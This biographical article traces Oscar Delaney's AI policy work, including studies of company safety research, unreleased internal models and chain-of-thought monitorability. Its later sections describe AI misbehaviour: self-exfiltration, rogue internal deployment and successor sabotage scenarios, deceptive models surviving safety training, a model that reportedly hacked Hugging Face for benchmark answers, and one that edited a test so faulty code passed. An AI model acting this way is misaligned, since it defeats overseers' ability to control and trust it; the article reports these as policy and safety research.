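# Oscar Delaney's career in AI policy research

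## Education, effective altruism and early research, to 2023

Oscar Delaney is a researcher and grantmaker who works on the risks of advanced AI. He studied at the University of Queensland in Australia, came to the field through effective altruism and biosecurity, and then joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the risks and national security effects of advanced AI. His reports there covered AI companies' published safety research, their use of unreleased models, and whether people can read an AI model's reasoning. By mid-2026 he had moved to Macroscopic, a funder of work on AI safety and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), where he makes grants and does research.

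Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI policy research is the study of what governments and companies should do about the risks and benefits of AI.

### Studies and first projects

The IAPS staff page listed his university subjects as mathematics, genetics and philosophy. It also listed three internships, without dates: policy adviser in the Australian government, quantitative trader in Hong Kong, and researcher on DNA synthesis screening in the UK. The trading job ran from November 2021 to February 2022 and the screening project took place in the summer of 2022, but his published biographies give no date for the government internship. He finished university in 2024, after all three internships.

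Delaney wrote in an older profile on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that GiveWell and "Singerian global health ethics" had drawn him to the movement. GiveWell evaluates charities by estimating how much good a donation does, and recommends a small number of them. "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more to prevent suffering abroad, and that distance does not reduce this obligation. Delaney read the essay in 2018. By the time he wrote the profile, he had also become interested in animal welfare and the long-term future.

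An undated profile by the University of Queensland's Liveris Academy describes Delaney as a student who wanted to spend his career working on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of the collapse of civilisation, and above all on the malicious use of biotechnology. The reasoning is longtermist: the future could hold billions of people for millions of years, so preventing its loss matters enormously. The profile does not mention AI.

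Delaney has two profiles on the EA Forum, one under his full name and one as OscarD. A copy of one of his 2022 posts lists OscarD as the author, while the author's replies to comments below it appear under the name Oscar Delaney.

The earliest listed post by OscarD, from June 2021, is a question about free will and effective altruism. In October 2021 he posted a report on crop pests and diseases, written for the Food Systems Handbook, a European think tank where he volunteered as a research analyst. In late 2022 he posted the results of a survey of 1,050 Australians, which found pessimism about the long-term future. He also posted a short investigation of flooding, which he judged an unpromising cause for donors.

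His genetics training led to a journal article. Biologists who study evolution in the laboratory often grow microbes for a day, move a small sample to fresh food and start again. Each transfer is a "bottleneck" that can wipe out a useful new mutation by chance. Longer growth gives mutations more time to arise and spread, but requires discarding more of the population at each transfer. *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* (Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter, 2023) showed that microbes adapt fastest when transfers are frequent and each discards very little of the population. The usual 24-hour cycle is convenient for the experimenter but has little theoretical justification.

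### DNA screening and alignment

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check what each customer wants made and refuse to sell certain sequences to people with no legitimate scientific use for them. Without this screening, someone could order the parts of an eradicated virus such as smallpox and assemble them.

Delaney studied DNA synthesis screening with Hanna Pálya as a fellow of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative (CERI), a summer programme that paired fellows with research mentors. Their mentor was Lalitha Sundaram. According to *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the pair asked whether the existing screening guidance was technically feasible. They compared list-based screening, which matches an order against known dangerous sequences and so can miss a sequence that is not on the list, with using machine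 learning to predict what a sequence would do, which might catch unfamiliar threats. Technical change complicates both approaches. Benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves, and simpler assembly methods let people build long sequences from pieces of about 50 base pairs, each of which may look harmless.

By December 2022 the two had produced a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review. CSER did not report which approach they preferred.

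The problem they worked on persisted after the project ended. The Center for Health Security (2025) wrote in April 2025 that screening was still voluntary in the United States and that companies that skipped it had a cost advantage. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that the public can identify.

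Delaney's first listed work on AI was an alignment project at SERI MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The programme combined talks and workshops with mentored, independent research, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS* (2023), a grant description by Open Philanthropy, one of the programme's funders. Delaney's profile doesn't give the project's date or subject, and his list of forum posts doesn't include a write-up of it.

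### Two criticisms of GiveWell's discount rate

On 27 October 2022 Delaney posted two entries to a competition for critiques of GiveWell's analysis. Both concerned its discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. GiveWell applied a 4% rate to gains in income but did not discount deaths prevented. The rate therefore matters most for deworming, which rids children of parasitic worms, because its estimated benefit is largely higher earnings decades later.

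In *GiveWell misuses discount rates* (2022) Delaney accepted 4% as a best guess and objected to the way GiveWell used it. Nobody knows the right rate, and the value of deworming does not rise and fall in a straight line with it. GiveWell assumed that the earnings gains start after 8 years and last for 40. If the discount rate is d, a benefit loses value each year by the factor r = 1/(1+d), and the total is proportional to

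r⁸ + r⁹ + … + r⁴⁷ = r⁸(1 − r⁴⁰)/(1 − r).

For a gain of one unit a year, the formula gives these values:

| Discount rate | Present value | Change from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.8 | +58% |
| 4% | 15.0 | none |
| 5% | 12.2 | −19% |
| 6% | 10.0 | −33% |
| 7% | 8.3 | −45% |

If 2% and 6% are equally likely, the average rate is still 4%, but the average value is 16.9, about 12% more than the 15.0 the formula gives at 4%. This is because lowering the rate adds more value than raising it by the same amount removes. The general rule is called Jensen's inequality, and one commenter congratulated Delaney on a "nice, clean argument" from it. He proposed assigning a probability to each possible rate, calculating the value at each one and taking the weighted average. He estimated that this could raise the cost-effectiveness of deworming by more than 10%.

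The logic is sound, but the size of the correction depends on how unsure one is. With equal chances of 3% and 5%, the gain shrinks to about 3%. Delaney did not claim to know the right spread and called his own numbers "very dodgy", but he wanted GiveWell to change its process.

The post also discussed the more general habit of multiplying best guesses together. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell combined the death rate among children, the share of deaths prevented and the cost of treatment. Delaney thought this was harmless because he could see no way the three would be correlated. A commenter pointed out that people pay more for things that work better, so cost and effectiveness may well be correlated. Delaney agreed that he had been "too bold", though he doubted that the effect was large. Others defended GiveWell on practical grounds, saying that its staff have limited time and that a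 more complex model creates more chances for error.

The second post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, accepted a single rate and argued that 4% was too low. Delaney, writing as OscarD (2022), broke the figure into its three parts. GiveWell allowed 1.7% for rising incomes, which make extra money worth less later, and 0.9% for benefits that compound over time, such as lower stress. The remaining 1.4% covered "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that some upheaval would stop the expected benefits from arriving. Delaney argued that transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that radically changes the world, was such an upheaval, and that many researchers expected it too soon for 1.4% to be enough.

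Delaney used two forecasts from August 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had studied the question at length, put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040 at 50%. A survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts had a median date of 2059. If the yearly chance x is constant, Cotra's forecast means (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, so x is about 3.8%. The same calculation over the survey's 37 years gives 1.9%. Delaney then added an allowance for the wars, pandemics and other shocks that he assumed GiveWell's 1.4% already covered, which brought the total rates to roughly 7% and 5%. In his copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet, these rates cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45–46% and 19%, respectively. He called the constant yearly chance naive because a better model would let it change over time.

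The two posts describe opposing effects, and on his figures the second is larger. The weak point in the case for the second effect is the assumption that TAI cancels the benefit. The commenter Michael St Jules replied that AI could take years to reach the poorest countries, and that saving a life might become more valuable if the survivor then lived longer and better. Delaney conceded that a slow transition weakened his conclusion, because he had been picturing a world that soon either collapsed or grew by 20% a year or more. Another commenter, RobertM, thought that any such delay would be too short to matter much.

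GiveWell replied publicly to the second post with a single line thanking him for the entry. When *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* appeared in 2023, Delaney asked in the comments why it had not discussed his first post. One of the reviewers answered that they had read the post and found its points valid, but had agreed with GiveWell to leave that aspect out. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research, assessed the review in *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026). The evaluator found constant rates of 4.0% or 4.3% reasonable for monetary benefits, but thought the right rate probably differs between regions by more than the gap between those two figures. That supports Delaney's doubts about a single precise number, though he had told a commenter that one probability distribution for all countries would capture most of the gain.

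### Hiring fellows and watching diplomats

By 2023 Delaney was helping to run the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) fellowship, which offered junior researchers a summer project with a research manager and an outside mentor. In *Hiring Retrospective* (August 2023), he described how the team chose 31 fellows from 631 applications. AI governance drew the most applications, 167, and nuclear risk the fewest, 51. The team interviewed 80 people, asked everyone in a subject area the same questions, and weighted the written application and the interview five to three. It had planned for about 20 fellows but took more, some of them remotely, because the applications were so good.

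ERA had asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the application form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey reported spending an average of 6.8 hours. Delaney called the two-hour request a mistake. He recommended a somewhat shorter form with an honest time estimate, clearer guidance on seniority, and a mock interview before the real ones. He also wanted one person to mark every answer to a given question. Different people had been marking whole applications, so their standards could differ, and a good early answer could influence how they marked the next.

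The team still considered interviews useful because application and interview scores were only partly correlated, so the interviews changed the ranking considerably. A commenter pointed out that ERA had interviewed only the people with the best applications, and that leaving out weaker applicants makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The interviews may therefore have added less new information than they seemed to. Delaney replied that he had not known of the research on this effect. The fellowship was still under way when he wrote, so he could not yet check either score against the fellows' work.

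In December 2023 he went to Geneva as an observer at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. He was part of a youth delegation, and NTI|Bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, paid for his trip. In *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention* (OscarD, 2023), he wrote that the convention is worth having but slow, dysfunctional and unlikely to do much to reduce biological risk.

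His case was partly technical and partly political. For the first time in 20 years, delegates discussed verification, meaning ways to check whether a country is secretly making weapons. Weapons laboratories can be small and look like any other, and the US delegation argued that with more than 10,000 biological laboratories in the world, inspectors might not reach a suspect one for decades. In the second week, Russia disputed the rules of procedure, which led to a fight over whether observers such as NATO and the EU could take part. Private talks replaced two days of meetings, and the delegates finally reported, in effect, that they had decided nothing and would meet again next year. Delaney thought effective monitoring would need something closer to a world government than a bigger budget for the treaty.

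Delaney had written the post in two hours, largely from intuition, and better-informed readers objected. David Manheim argued that the convention may have prevented a lot over 50 years, and that it gives experts a place, perhaps the only one, to warn governments about new biological dangers. Sarah Weiler worried about the original title, which described Delaney as weakly against the convention. She argued that disparaging a treaty that works mainly through norms weakens it. Delaney changed the title. He said his estimate of the convention's value had fallen from about +20 to +10, and that he still wanted it to be larger and better, but was now less keen to work for it or as a diplomat at its negotiations.

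## Joining IAPS and surveying companies' safety research, 2024

By September 2024, the year he finished university, Delaney was a research assistant at IAPS. He co-wrote a report that month, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, with Oliver Guest, a research analyst at the institute, and Zoe Williams, its acting co-director (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024).

In 2023 Guest had co-written an IAPS report on how best to promote alignment research in the public interest, and Williams had co-written one on what companies can do when a model they have already released turns out to be dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' author page for Jam Kraprayoon, who works at IAPS on policy responses to new AI capabilities, mentions a Policy & Standards team at the institute.

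### Forum posts on AI strategy and the far future

Delaney's most popular forum post of 2024 was *Summary of Situational Awareness*, posted on 8 June, which summarised an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any remote job, by about 2027. He argued that more computing power, better algorithms and better ways of using models could together increase effective computing power 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold within four years. Millions of copies of the resulting AGI could then do AI research, fit a decade of progress into less than a year, and produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

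Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China and stop it from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He expected the US government to take over AGI development, which would make much of the existing work on regulating AI companies irrelevant. Delaney reported these views, along with objections and Aschenbrenner's replies, without endorsing any of them. One objection was that a shortage of computing power would hold back even a huge workforce of AI researchers. Aschenbrenner partly agreed, but thought that 100,000 times as much research labour would still speed up progress about tenfold.

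In October he summarised a strategy report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The think tank wanted the US to lead in AI and five other fields, including biotechnology and semiconductors, and to limit AI regulation to high-risk uses. In *Eric Schmidt’s blueprint for US technology strategy*, Delaney called most of the recommendations vague and one set "fancy-sounding truisms". The report's timing interested him because it came out in May, before Aschenbrenner published, so Washington's technology and security experts seemed to be moving towards similar views on their own.

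Other posts dealt with the far future. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* starts from a formula for the total value of the future:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt,

where τ is the time until extinction and v(t) is the value of the world at time t. Nobody knows V, so Delaney drew three probability distributions for it. If terrible futures are reasonably likely, preventing them deserves priority. If they are very unlikely but good futures vary enormously in value, turning a good future into a superb one could matter more than preventing extinction. If extinction is likely and the surviving futures are all moderately good, preventing extinction comes first. He drew no conclusion about which distribution is right and suspected that people mostly rely on intuition. A commenter objected that a high risk of extinction is not itself a reason to work on it, because what counts is how much anyone can reduce it.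 Delaney agreed in principle, but thought that bigger risks are usually easier to reduce.

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who oppose new housing near their homes with people who might oppose a very large future population because they fear for their own welfare. People alive today have an obvious interest in avoiding extinction but less interest in making the future big. Delaney took this as a slight reason to promote longtermism rather than only working on extinction risks. In *Space settlers will favour meat alternatives*, he suggested that the first people to settle space would be unusually keen on technology, and therefore on meat substitutes, so there would be fewer farmed animals in the far future.

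### Against "wise" AI

In July Delaney entered an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, and argued against its premise. The organisers had defined wisdom as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Delaney replied that this describes good reasoning in general, and defined wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. He compared wisdom to the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network has learned from a vast number of games and picks out promising moves almost instantly. He compared careful reasoning to the program's separate search, which then works through how the game might continue.

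Delaney wanted AI that reasons carefully and reports its reasoning truthfully, so that people can check the steps and make the moral judgements themselves. He called this a "Peter Singer AI", as opposed to a "Dalai Lama AI" full of insights that are hard to verify. He preferred the first because intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify. AlphaGo's policy network can list its preferred moves but cannot explain them, and people often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards. Early AGI might have better intuitions than people but still not be reliable enough to trust blindly. He left open the possibility of later letting AI make important decisions without explaining them, once people are very confident in it.

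One commenter held "the exact opposite" view and linked to AI Impacts' *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, which argues that wisdom may lead to more wisdom, because a wiser system can better tell good advice from bad and spot assumptions that need questioning. If so, holding back wise AI could mean giving up a great deal. But people would still have to distinguish a wise system from one that only sounds wise, which was Delaney's original worry. A second commenter agreed with Delaney, preferring AI with superhuman skill at honest chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes in human language before it answers, to AI with better unspoken intuition.

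Delaney won one of ten runner-up prizes of $500, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judge Linh Chi Nguyen liked his challenge to the premise but wanted him to ask what attracted the organisers to wisdom and whether some part of it was worth building into AI. David Manley, another judge, recommended the essay as a counterweight to the winning entry. Manley also thought that clear, checkable reasoning is part of what makes a judgement wise, which supports Delaney's advice about what to build but not his definition of wisdom.

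### Counting the companies' papers

Governments and philanthropists who fund safety research may waste money on work that AI companies would do anyway. Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which topics the companies were covering and which they would probably neglect, so they surveyed safety research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024.

A paper qualified if it was on one of the companies' websites or its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. It also had to be relevant to "safe AI development", meaning developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. This excluded research on managing models after their release. The authors searched the websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for safety-related words in titles. They drew up 11 categories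 from existing research agendas and conversations with experts, then put each paper in the category that fitted best. They also had a language model sort the papers, and reviewed its choices.

A correction on 25 September 2024 fixed a coding error and raised the total from 61 papers to 80. Ten of the 19 added papers were on human feedback.

| Category | Aim | Papers, corrected | Papers, first version | Expected company effort |
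|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, including on tasks that people find hard to judge | 31 | 21 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 | 17 | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 8 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 7 | No large fall |
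| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 2 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Develop fundamentally safer alternatives to current methods | 2 | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 0 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Train models to behave badly in order to study them | 1 | 1 | Continued neglect |
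| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 | Continued neglect |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0 | Some growth |

The four largest categories made up 86% of the corrected total. Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, so Delaney and his co-authors suggested that the size of that category might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives shared by all three companies.

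The dataset missed some relevant work. Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on the forum LessWrong under the title *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the dataset left out about half of the company's interpretability research from the period. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. He declined to add them because doing so for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent. The study counted Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates", because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but not similar blog posts from Google DeepMind. Its comparison between companies is therefore less reliable than its broad ranking of topics.

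Paper counts also don't measure quality. Stein-Perlman called the method crude for this reason, and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, rejected counting papers as a way to compare research inside and outside the companies. Other researchers still found the collection useful. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) combined the collection's papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites with a larger database to produce a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities.

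### Incentives and the forecast

Companies may keep safety research private to protect a commercial advantage, to avoid helping attackers, or because writing papers takes time. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, help or hurt it with regulators, and make its products more useful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback does well on all three counts. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. It becomes more helpful and less likely to insult users or produce illegal content. Debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, belongs to the same category but was years from practical use. Delaney and his coauthors expected companies to concentrate on methods that would become useful sooner.

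A company with a strong incentive to do research may still do it badly. Companies need safety evaluations to show that their models are safe, but they also benefit from tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and his co-authors therefore thought that governments and philanthropists should consider funding evaluations regardless of how much evaluation work companies were doing.

They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly to study the behaviour and test remedies. The name comes from biology, where researchers study organisms such as mice to learn about humans. In the best-known example at the time, Anthropic researchers and others trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. Delaney and his co-authors thought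 companies had several reasons to avoid such work. It could alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules, and make a company look negligent if an accident followed from a danger it knew about. A LessWrong commenter, sanyer, pointed out that the work could instead weaken the case for regulation, because if researchers struggled to produce misaligned models, that would suggest that alignment is easier.

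Multi-agent safety concerns harm from interactions between AI systems. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading programs reacted to one another and helped to briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Companies have less reason to prevent such failures when it is hard to tell which of them is to blame. However, the count of zero understated existing work, because the search rules excluded the papers on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents that DeepMind had already built.

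Safety by design would replace deep learning, which underlies today's leading models, with a fundamentally safer method. One proposal is to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below a set limit. Delaney and his coauthors thought such research too slow and speculative for companies whose existing methods were working well.

Sanyer also asked why the list left out AI control, which had no papers and offered companies few obvious benefits. According to the study, nothing about control conflicted with the companies' interests, so they might take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. The forecast was therefore based on judgements about each topic as well as paper counts.

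The forecast for model organisms soon looked wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained on bad answers in narrow subjects misbehaved more broadly, and that a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might continue with a method it had pioneered, so OpenAI's work is stronger evidence against their forecast. They had also left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their analysis, and those values may help explain why the research continued.

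The result on multi-agent safety was mixed. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that AGI might first emerge from many less capable agents working together, and proposed overseeing them in controlled markets. This was new work on a supposedly neglected topic, but the study had already singled out Google DeepMind as active in the field.

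The forecast was more accurate for safety by design. The three companies' leading models of 2025 still used deep learning. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included Google DeepMind researchers, offered provable protection against some attacks hidden in the text that a model reads. It put a protective layer of software around an ordinary language model without changing the model itself. Outside the companies, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had by 2024 committed £59 million to the more ambitious goal of AI with formal safety guarantees.

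## Reports on unreleased AI models and readable AI reasoning, from 2025

After the mapping study, which could cover only companies' published research, Delaney turned in 2025 to AI models that companies had not released. These became his main subject at IAPS. That year he co-wrote an op-ed, a report and an essay about them, as well as a report on how to keep AI models' reasoning readable.

Internal use means a company using its own unreleased models, or versions of its released models with extra abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. For example, engineers might write code with a new model while colleagues are still testing its safety, or use a version of a public model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

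In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (July 2025), Ashwin Acharya and Delaney explained why unreleased AI systems deserved attention. Companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them, and those systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Outside researchers can test a public model, but they may not know that an internal one exists. Acharya, the first author, was an independent researcher who had previously worked with IAPS and the research organisation RAND.

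### Theft and sabotage by foreign governments

The op-ed, which Delaney wrote with Christopher Covino, a senior policy adviser at IAPS, came first. It appeared in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, in spring 2025. IAPS had linked to it by 9 May, and it describes the US government's AI Action Plan, published that July, as forthcoming.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by Covino and Delaney, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was only 7 to 10 months behind American AI. China could close that gap by stealing an unreleased model. Its military could use the model directly, its hackers could use it to find software flaws, and its AI companies could use it to speed up their research. The companies could also distil the model, which means training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had already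 done with its own models. Stealing and distilling a model would get around US export controls on advanced chips, because the thief would skip the most expensive stage of training.

Covino and Delaney also feared that an attacker might sabotage a model meant for the US military or critical infrastructure by giving it hidden deceptive behaviour of the kind Anthropic researchers had deliberately produced.

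To show that the danger was real, they cited a 150% rise in China-related hacking in 2024, as measured by the security company CrowdStrike, a 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets. These cases show that AI companies can lose valuable information, but none of them was the theft of a leading model, which is a much larger and better-guarded file.

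The op-ed's advice was for the US government:

- Learn what internal models can do, including those that companies never plan to release.
- Have intelligence agencies look for foreign attacks on AI developers and warn the companies quickly.
- Publish voluntary security guidelines and keep them up to date.
- Make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency in charge of supporting it.
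- Encourage companies to set up a centre for sharing information about threats.

They also suggested that the new administration consider requiring companies to secure models that they store or train abroad, as earlier export control proposals had done. This is the closest that Delaney's listed work at IAPS comes to export controls. His biography at AI Frontiers, an online magazine, describes his subject as "the geopolitics of AI", but IAPS lists no work by him on chip security.

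### Models that act against their developers

The July report covered theft, misuse and sabotage by outsiders. Acharya and Delaney judged that the industry's security was probably too weak to stop attackers as capable as a foreign government. They also warned that the model itself might learn harmful behaviour, a danger that better security would not remove, and described three ways this could go wrong.

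In an "internal rogue deployment", a model starts unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers. The copies could work without the usual monitoring, although the company could still shut them down if it found them. In "self-exfiltration", the model copies itself to computers outside the company, where its developer can no longer switch it off. In "successor sabotage", a model that helps build later models corrupts them. This would be hard to undo because the fault could outlast the model that caused it.

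Acharya and Delaney presented these as possibilities for future systems. The general worry became more credible in 2026 when, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. IAPS called it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. Neither account describes the model copying itself or tampering with a successor, so the incident is evidence that developers can lose control of a model's actions, but not that any of the three scenarios has happened.

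Acharya and Delaney wanted the AI industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research as the risks grew. They called on companies, universities and government to work together on developing security measures designed for AI. They also argued that the US government should evaluate more internal systems and give companies intelligence about the people trying to attack them.

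### Apollo Research's version of the problem

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had published *AI Behind Closed Doors* on the same subject three months earlier, on 17 April 2025. Apollo Research defined its term, "internal deployment", as making a system available only within the company that developed it.

Both reports warn that if a company uses a misaligned model to do AI research, the model could influence its successors and people could gradually lose control. Acharya and Delaney's other main worry was outsiders getting access, while *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned that the company itself could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

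Tight security keeps thieves out, but it doesn't restrain a company that abuses its lead, and secrecy may make the abuse harder to see. A government worried about both dangers therefore needs companies to protect their models better and disclose more to officials, and Delaney and Acharya soon asked for both.

By December 2025, other researchers had cited both reports in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* to support the point that an advanced model can do harm before its public release.

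### The gap between internal and public models

On 28 August 2025, AI Frontiers published *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay by Delaney and Acharya (2025) for a wider audience. It opened with an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be publicly available for months. Google similarly had a coding assistant for its own engineers, trained on company data.

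They expected the gap to widen. A company whose AI can speed up research may gain more by keeping it than by selling it to competitors, and this incentive grows as AI gets better at research. They cited the testing organisation METR, which found that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. The length of task models could complete at that success rate was doubling roughly every seven months. Two more doublings would bring it to eight hours, a full working day, by about October 2026.

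The size of the gap matters to the national security argument. A country that copies models only after their release will always be some months behind, so stealing an internal model is worth much more if it is far ahead of the released ones. Delaney and Acharya gave examples of the gap but did not measure it. They also gave less weight to companies' need for revenue, which is a strong reason to release their best models.

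The essay used a five-level security scale from RAND. Level one stops amateur hackers, and level five should withstand the world's most capable attackers, with protections comparable to those around nuclear weapons. Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. The essay also mentioned accidents, such as when a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 internal models from the AI company xAI.

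Delaney and Acharya gave three reasons why companies might not protect their models well enough, even though no company wants a competitor to steal its work. Level-five security would cost more than any single company could afford, and would slow down research in a race where the less careful company might win. Some security work, such as fixing bugs in free software that everyone uses, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Good security also takes years to build, so a company that waits for a serious breach will start too late.

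The first answer is the strongest, because a company whose model is stolen bears only part of the damage. If a hostile government used the model for cyberattacks, the victims would bear much of the rest, and the company would have no commercial reason to spend enough to protect them. The point about shared software is sound but narrower, since it doesn't apply to a company's own servers and staff.

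Delaney and Acharya wanted the US government to require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. They also proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models before release, start its voluntary tests earlier in development. Key staff at some companies might need security clearances. If companies gave cybersecurity firms access to a new model in the months before its release, the firms could find and fix software flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

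They compared AI with nuclear power to persuade readers who disliked regulation. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public alarm led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. Modest rules that tightened as AI became more capable might prevent both an accident and an overreaction to it.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with trusted partners, according to the America First Policy Institute. Because the testing period depends on a planned release, a company could still use a model internally without submitting it. Delaney had returned to the subject of internal use in April 2026, publishing a proposed standard for companies' reports on it.

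### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Better oversight of internal models also requires some way to tell what a model is trying to do. One method is to read the model's chain of thought. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Oliver Guest (his co-author on the mapping study) and Renan Araujo asked how to stop competition from making this impossible. IAPS published the report in September or October 2025.

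A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a long problem, it builds on the earlier steps in its chain of thought. A person or another AI system can read the same steps and intervene if they reveal a bad plan. In one experiment, a model that was supposed to make some code work wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" the test, then changed the test so that the faulty code would pass.

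The report built on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Delaney and his co-authors focused on new designs that might eliminate written reasoning. In a design nicknamed "neuralese", the model passes its internal numbers back into itself without first reducing them to a token. A choice from 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while the internal numbers can carry far more. The model might therefore reason more efficiently, but nobody could read its reasoning without new methods for interpreting those numbers.

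This creates a coordination problem. Every company might prefer that models reason readably, yet each could fear that a competitor will switch to a cheaper design and overtake it. Delaney and colleagues called the cost to a developer of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax", and their framework compares it with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, companies may keep their models readable with little outside pressure. If it is large but society gains more than developers lose, stronger coordination makes sense. If it exceeds the benefit, readable reasoning is not worth preserving.

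One of the three authors set out the options in a LessWrong post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*:

| Form of coordination | How it would work | When it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies all promise to keep reasoning readable | The tax is fairly low |
| National or state policy | A government requires readable reasoning in advanced models, or buys only models that have it | Promises are not enough, but one government's rules would be |
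| International agreement | Countries including the US and China accept the same limits | Governments fear that AI development would move abroad or that their own companies would fall behind |

Each option needs a way to check that companies are complying, and the report sketched several. It also made three recommendations, described as worthwhile whatever the size of the tax. Developers should test how well others can monitor their models' reasoning and publish the results. Governments should prepare to verify compliance with future rules. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the new designs in case they become standard anyway.

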